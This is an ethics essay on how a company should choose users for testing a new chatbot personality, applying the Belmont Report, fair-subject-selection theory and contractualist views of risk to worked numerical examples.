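Choosing research subjects for convenience is an old problem in medicine. *The Belmont Report*, which a US national commission wrote in 1979, describes how research subjects in the 19th and early 20th centuries were mostly poor hospital patients, while private patients received most of the benefits. The commission warned against choosing people because they are easy to find or manipulate. It expressly declined to set policy for social experiments, so its principles apply to chatbots only by analogy.

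A lottery gives every user the same chance of being selected, but their chances of being harmed still differ. Someone in crisis who gets the new personality is 2,000 times as likely to suffer serious harm as an ordinary user who gets it. That difference matters much more to both of them than an equal chance of selection. A lottery may also fail to reassure people who dislike randomized tests as such.

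### Exposing only people who agree

Philosophers of technology doubt that consent works as a general rule for risk. Hansson points out that if everyone had to agree to every risk, any resident could stop all the others from driving. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, makes a similar argument about introducing new technologies, which he regards as a social experiment. Engineers often cannot identify everyone a new technology might affect, and cannot describe risks that nobody knows yet.

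Only part of this argument applies to a chatbot. The company knows which accounts will get the new personality and can ask each user. Anyone who refuses can keep the old version without stopping others from trying the new one. The company still can't ask a user's relatives or describe unknown dangers, but neither is a good reason not to ask the user.

Where individual consent is impractical, van de Poel proposes that people should at least know about the experiment, be able to influence it and be able to leave. He also proposes that a democratically legitimate body should approve it. A company-appointed review board would not meet that last condition, though a public regulator might.

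Consent also affects how much risk is acceptable. MacKay and Saylor, in *Four Faces of Fair Subject Selection*, compare medical research to a blood service whose donors are mostly poor, busy or in worse health than average. Relying on these donors is somewhat unfair, but the service should not turn them away, because they have chosen to give and patients need the blood. By this reasoning, a company could accept volunteers who are less able than others to bear a moderate risk.

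It does not cover people in an undisclosed A/B test, because they have not volunteered. They are more like bystanders to a medical study, for whom MacKay and Saylor set a stricter limit on risk. MacKay and Saylor note that it may be fair to ask a neighbor for a kidney, but not to expose him to the same risk by dumping pollution on his land.

### Matching burdens to benefits

Hansson tests several rules for when one person may expose another to risk. Allowing any risk that brings a greater benefit to someone would let a factory poison its neighbors for the sake of distant customers. Allowing only risks that benefit the person exposed would stop nearly all traffic, because drivers endanger strangers who gain nothing from their trips. He therefore looks at whole systems of risk, in which a person may accept the danger from other drivers because the same system allows her to drive.

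But such a system could still expose one class of workers to nearly all the danger and leave them only slightly better off than they would be outside society. Hansson's final version therefore requires an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to the exposed person's advantage. Always testing on free users would resemble Hansson's unequal society, even though those users might gain something because they get a useful chatbot. A system in which everyone sometimes goes first and benefits when others do comes much closer to his standard.

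The company usually gains most from a successful change, which is a good reason to test it on its own staff first. But a company has too few employees to reveal a rare harm, and some may feel unable to refuse a manager's request. The company can take on more of the burden by paying for care when a test harms someone.

The same change can also benefit one user and burden another. A warmer personality might help a shy person practice conversation but encourage someone else's delusions. MacKay and Saylor propose excluding people who face unacceptably high risks and offering the study widely to everyone else who qualifies, without targeting any group except to make the results representative.

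### Protecting people least able to bear harm

The Belmont commission wanted researchers to recruit less burdened groups first when a study is risky and offers participants no treatment, unless the research directly relates to the burdened group's own condition. Van de Poel similarly asks experimenters to leave out vulnerable people, give them extra protection, or make sure they particularly benefit. In the example, volunteers are the best choice under these rules and free users are the worst.

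However, leaving people out can also harm them. MacKay and Saylor describe how researchers excluded pregnant women from studies as vulnerable or at too much risk, which left doctors with less knowledge about how to treat them. To handle such conflicts, they divide fair selection into four parts:

- Fair inclusion means studying enough kinds of people for the results to benefit society fairly.
- Fair burden sharing means distributing the costs of taking part fairly and excluding people who face unacceptably high risks.
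- Fair opportunity means giving people a fair chance to join a study that is likely to benefit them.
- Fair distribution of third-party risks means choosing participants so that any danger to others is also fairly shared.

Inclusion usually takes priority over opportunity and burden sharing, but not over the limit on unacceptably high risk. Protecting third parties generally comes before inclusion. A company could therefore refuse to test a chatbot on someone whose delusions focus on a neighbor, even if that person's conversations would be informative.

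The table ranks the three groups of one million under each rule, assuming the company plans to give everyone the new personality if the test goes well.

| Rule | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least harm during the test | Volunteers | Random sample | Free users |
| Least total harm, everyone tested at once | Random sample | Free users | Volunteers |
| Least total harm, tested in steps | Free users | Random sample | Volunteers |
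| Equal chance of selection | Random sample | Volunteers, if anyone can apply | Free users |
| Consent | Volunteers | Random sample and free users (tied) | |
| Burdens shared by those who benefit | Random sample | Volunteers | Free users |
| Fewest people in crisis exposed | Volunteers | Random sample | Free users |

Only one rule puts free users first, and a larger random sample serves that rule's purpose better. The choice is therefore between volunteers, who have agreed to go first, and a random sample, which is more likely to protect everyone who gets the change later.

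### Prospects beforehand and complaints afterward

Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that an action is right only if it can be justified to each person. They compare the strongest complaint any individual could make against each option. They don't add up small complaints, so sparing any number of people a headache cannot justify letting one person die. They disagree about how to apply this to risk, and the answer affects whether a random test is fair.

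In *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), the philosopher Johann Frick looks at each person's prospects before anyone knows who will suffer, which is called the ex ante view. Rüger explains this view in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) with Frick's example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they get one of three vaccines.

1. The first vaccine saves every child but paralyzes one of each child's legs.
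2. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying.
3. The third saves 999,000 children completely but is certain to fail for 1,000 others, whose names everyone knows.

If a healthy life is worth 10, death 0 and life with a paralyzed leg 8, the second vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for each child. It is therefore better for every child than the first vaccine, and Frick would choose it even though about 1,000 children will die. He would choose even the first vaccine over the third, because the third would mean certain death for 1,000 known children.

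On the rival ex post view, the complaint of whoever actually suffers counts in full. At least one child will almost certainly die if the children get the second vaccine, and that child's complaint is stronger than a complaint about a paralyzed leg. The vaccine maker would therefore have to choose the first vaccine.

In the chatbot example, a random test looks fair on the ex ante view if the company would otherwise release the personality untested. If the company tests the personality on a million people at once, a typical user's risk falls from 1 in 200,000 to about 1 in 12 million, and the risk for someone in crisis falls from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 30,000. The lower figures include both the chance of being in the test and the chance that the test misses the harm. The company could tell everyone, including those who are harmed, that the test had improved their prospects.

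The same test is harder to defend on the ex post view, because there is a 99.3% chance that someone in it will suffer serious harm. If the alternative is to keep a safe old version, that person's complaint outweighs other people's interest in a more pleasant chatbot, so the company should not run the test. But if the company would otherwise release the change untested, about 500 people could have equally strong complaints. Scanlon allows the number of people affected to break such ties, which favors the test. The two views therefore conflict most when the company could keep the old version.

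Many philosophers find the ex post view too strict. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) discusses people who never fly but live under flight paths, where falling aircraft parts occasionally injure someone. If one severe injury is foreseeable and nobody can compensate for it, the view prohibits air travel. Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable when each of *n* people faces a risk of roughly 1/*n*, so that on average one of them will suffer it. All three test groups exceed this threshold. A random test of 10,000 people would fall below it, with only 0.05 expected harms, but a company that ran hundreds of similar tests would exceed it overall. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Fried (2015) argues more generally that contractualist principles either add up harms under another name or would rule out nearly all action.

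The ex ante view has the opposite weakness, because it can make ignorance valuable. Rüger imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in separate boxes. You must let him either shoot the one person in a weak box, who will die, or shoot at the other 25, who will survive with a minor permanent disfigurement. If you can see who is in the weak box, contractualists would save that person. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak one, and so has better prospects if the villain shoots that box (9.62 out of 10, against 9.52). Frick's view therefore implies letting the person in it die. Rüger thinks that making the boxes opaque should not change what is right.

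A company could create the same kind of ignorance by not checking which test users are in crisis, so that every user seems to face the same small risk. According to Rüger, Frick allows decision-makers to remain ignorant when finding out would be very expensive. That might excuse a small startup, but it would hardly excuse a company that already scans conversations for signs of distress. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a third view, which discounts complaints according to objective risk rather than the decision-maker's ignorance.

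The two main views also differ on compensation. Suppose one person in a million suffers an injury that would take $500,000 to compensate. Endörfer argues that the ex ante view gives no reason to pay the injured person $500,000 rather than pay everyone at risk 50 cents in advance, since the expected value is the same. He calls it callous to tell the injured person that the 50 cents was enough. By this argument, a company that gives all test users a small credit has not met its duty to the few who suffer serious harm. A company cannot compensate a user who dies by suicide, so in that case it has to rely on prevention.

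### Combining the rules

A company can follow several of these rules if it applies them at different stages.

1. It looks for known dangers without exposing users, by testing the model automatically and having clinicians grade its replies. Van de Poel likewise makes it a condition that no other reasonable way of learning about the risks remains.
2. Staff and volunteers try the change after the company has told them what it knows and suspects. They agree to the risk and can catch common faults.
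3. The company draws a random sample across plans and countries, leaving out users it knows to be at high risk. It enlarges the sample in steps, tells people that they have a new version and lets them switch back.
4. It releases the change to everyone if no serious harm appears.

The early stages rely on consent, and the random sample corrects for differences between volunteers and other users. Drawing the sample from different plans and countries keeps the risk from falling on any single group that is easy to test on or has little power to complain. Small steps limit the harm if the company has misjudged the danger.

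People in the random sample still have not agreed to the test in advance. The company could invite people at random, but many would decline, and the test would again consist of volunteers. Telling people about the test and giving them an easy way out is weaker than getting their consent, but more respectful than testing in secret. This approach is reasonable only for a change that seems low-risk after the first two stages.

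When the new version repairs something dangerous, the company should shorten the sequence or skip some stages.

### People left out of the test

The most serious objection is that the high-risk users the company leaves out of the third stage still get the new personality on full release, although nobody has studied its effects on people like them.

Suppose the company in the example can identify 80% of users in crisis. Excluding them reduces the number of users in crisis in the random sample from 2,000 to 400 and the expected harms in a one-step test from 5 to 1.8. But the chance of seeing no harm rises from 0.7% to about 17%, and if the company saw no harm and released the change, nearly 500 people would be harmed. In total, the company should expect about 84 serious harms instead of 8. The exclusion is meant to protect the users in crisis whom it keeps out of the test, but it raises their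 overall risk of serious harm from about 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 3,000.

*Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (John 2014) discusses a conflict in public health between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. This kind of exclusion does neither, because it increases total harm and is worse for the people at highest risk. Frick could not defend it by appealing to their prospects, and on the ex post view more people would end up with serious complaints.

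Exclusion makes sense only if the company also keeps these users on the old version after everyone else has changed. It could then test the new version for them separately, starting by having clinicians judge its replies in difficult conversations. If the results suggested that the new version was safer for people in crisis, the company could offer it to small groups of adults who were well enough to decide, watch them closely and stop at the first serious harm. If the results were worse, these users would have no reason to get the change at any stage.

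This protection is incomplete and can be expensive. In the example, the company would fail to identify 40,000 of its 200,000 users in crisis, and a full release would seriously harm about 80 of them. The company would also have to keep an old model running, possibly for years, and that model may have dangers of its own.

A company that cannot keep the old version available should include high-risk users in the random sample in their normal proportion, with someone ready to step in when a conversation becomes dangerous. Some vulnerable people would then bear a risk that the Belmont commission would rather place on others, but they would face the same change a few weeks later anyway.
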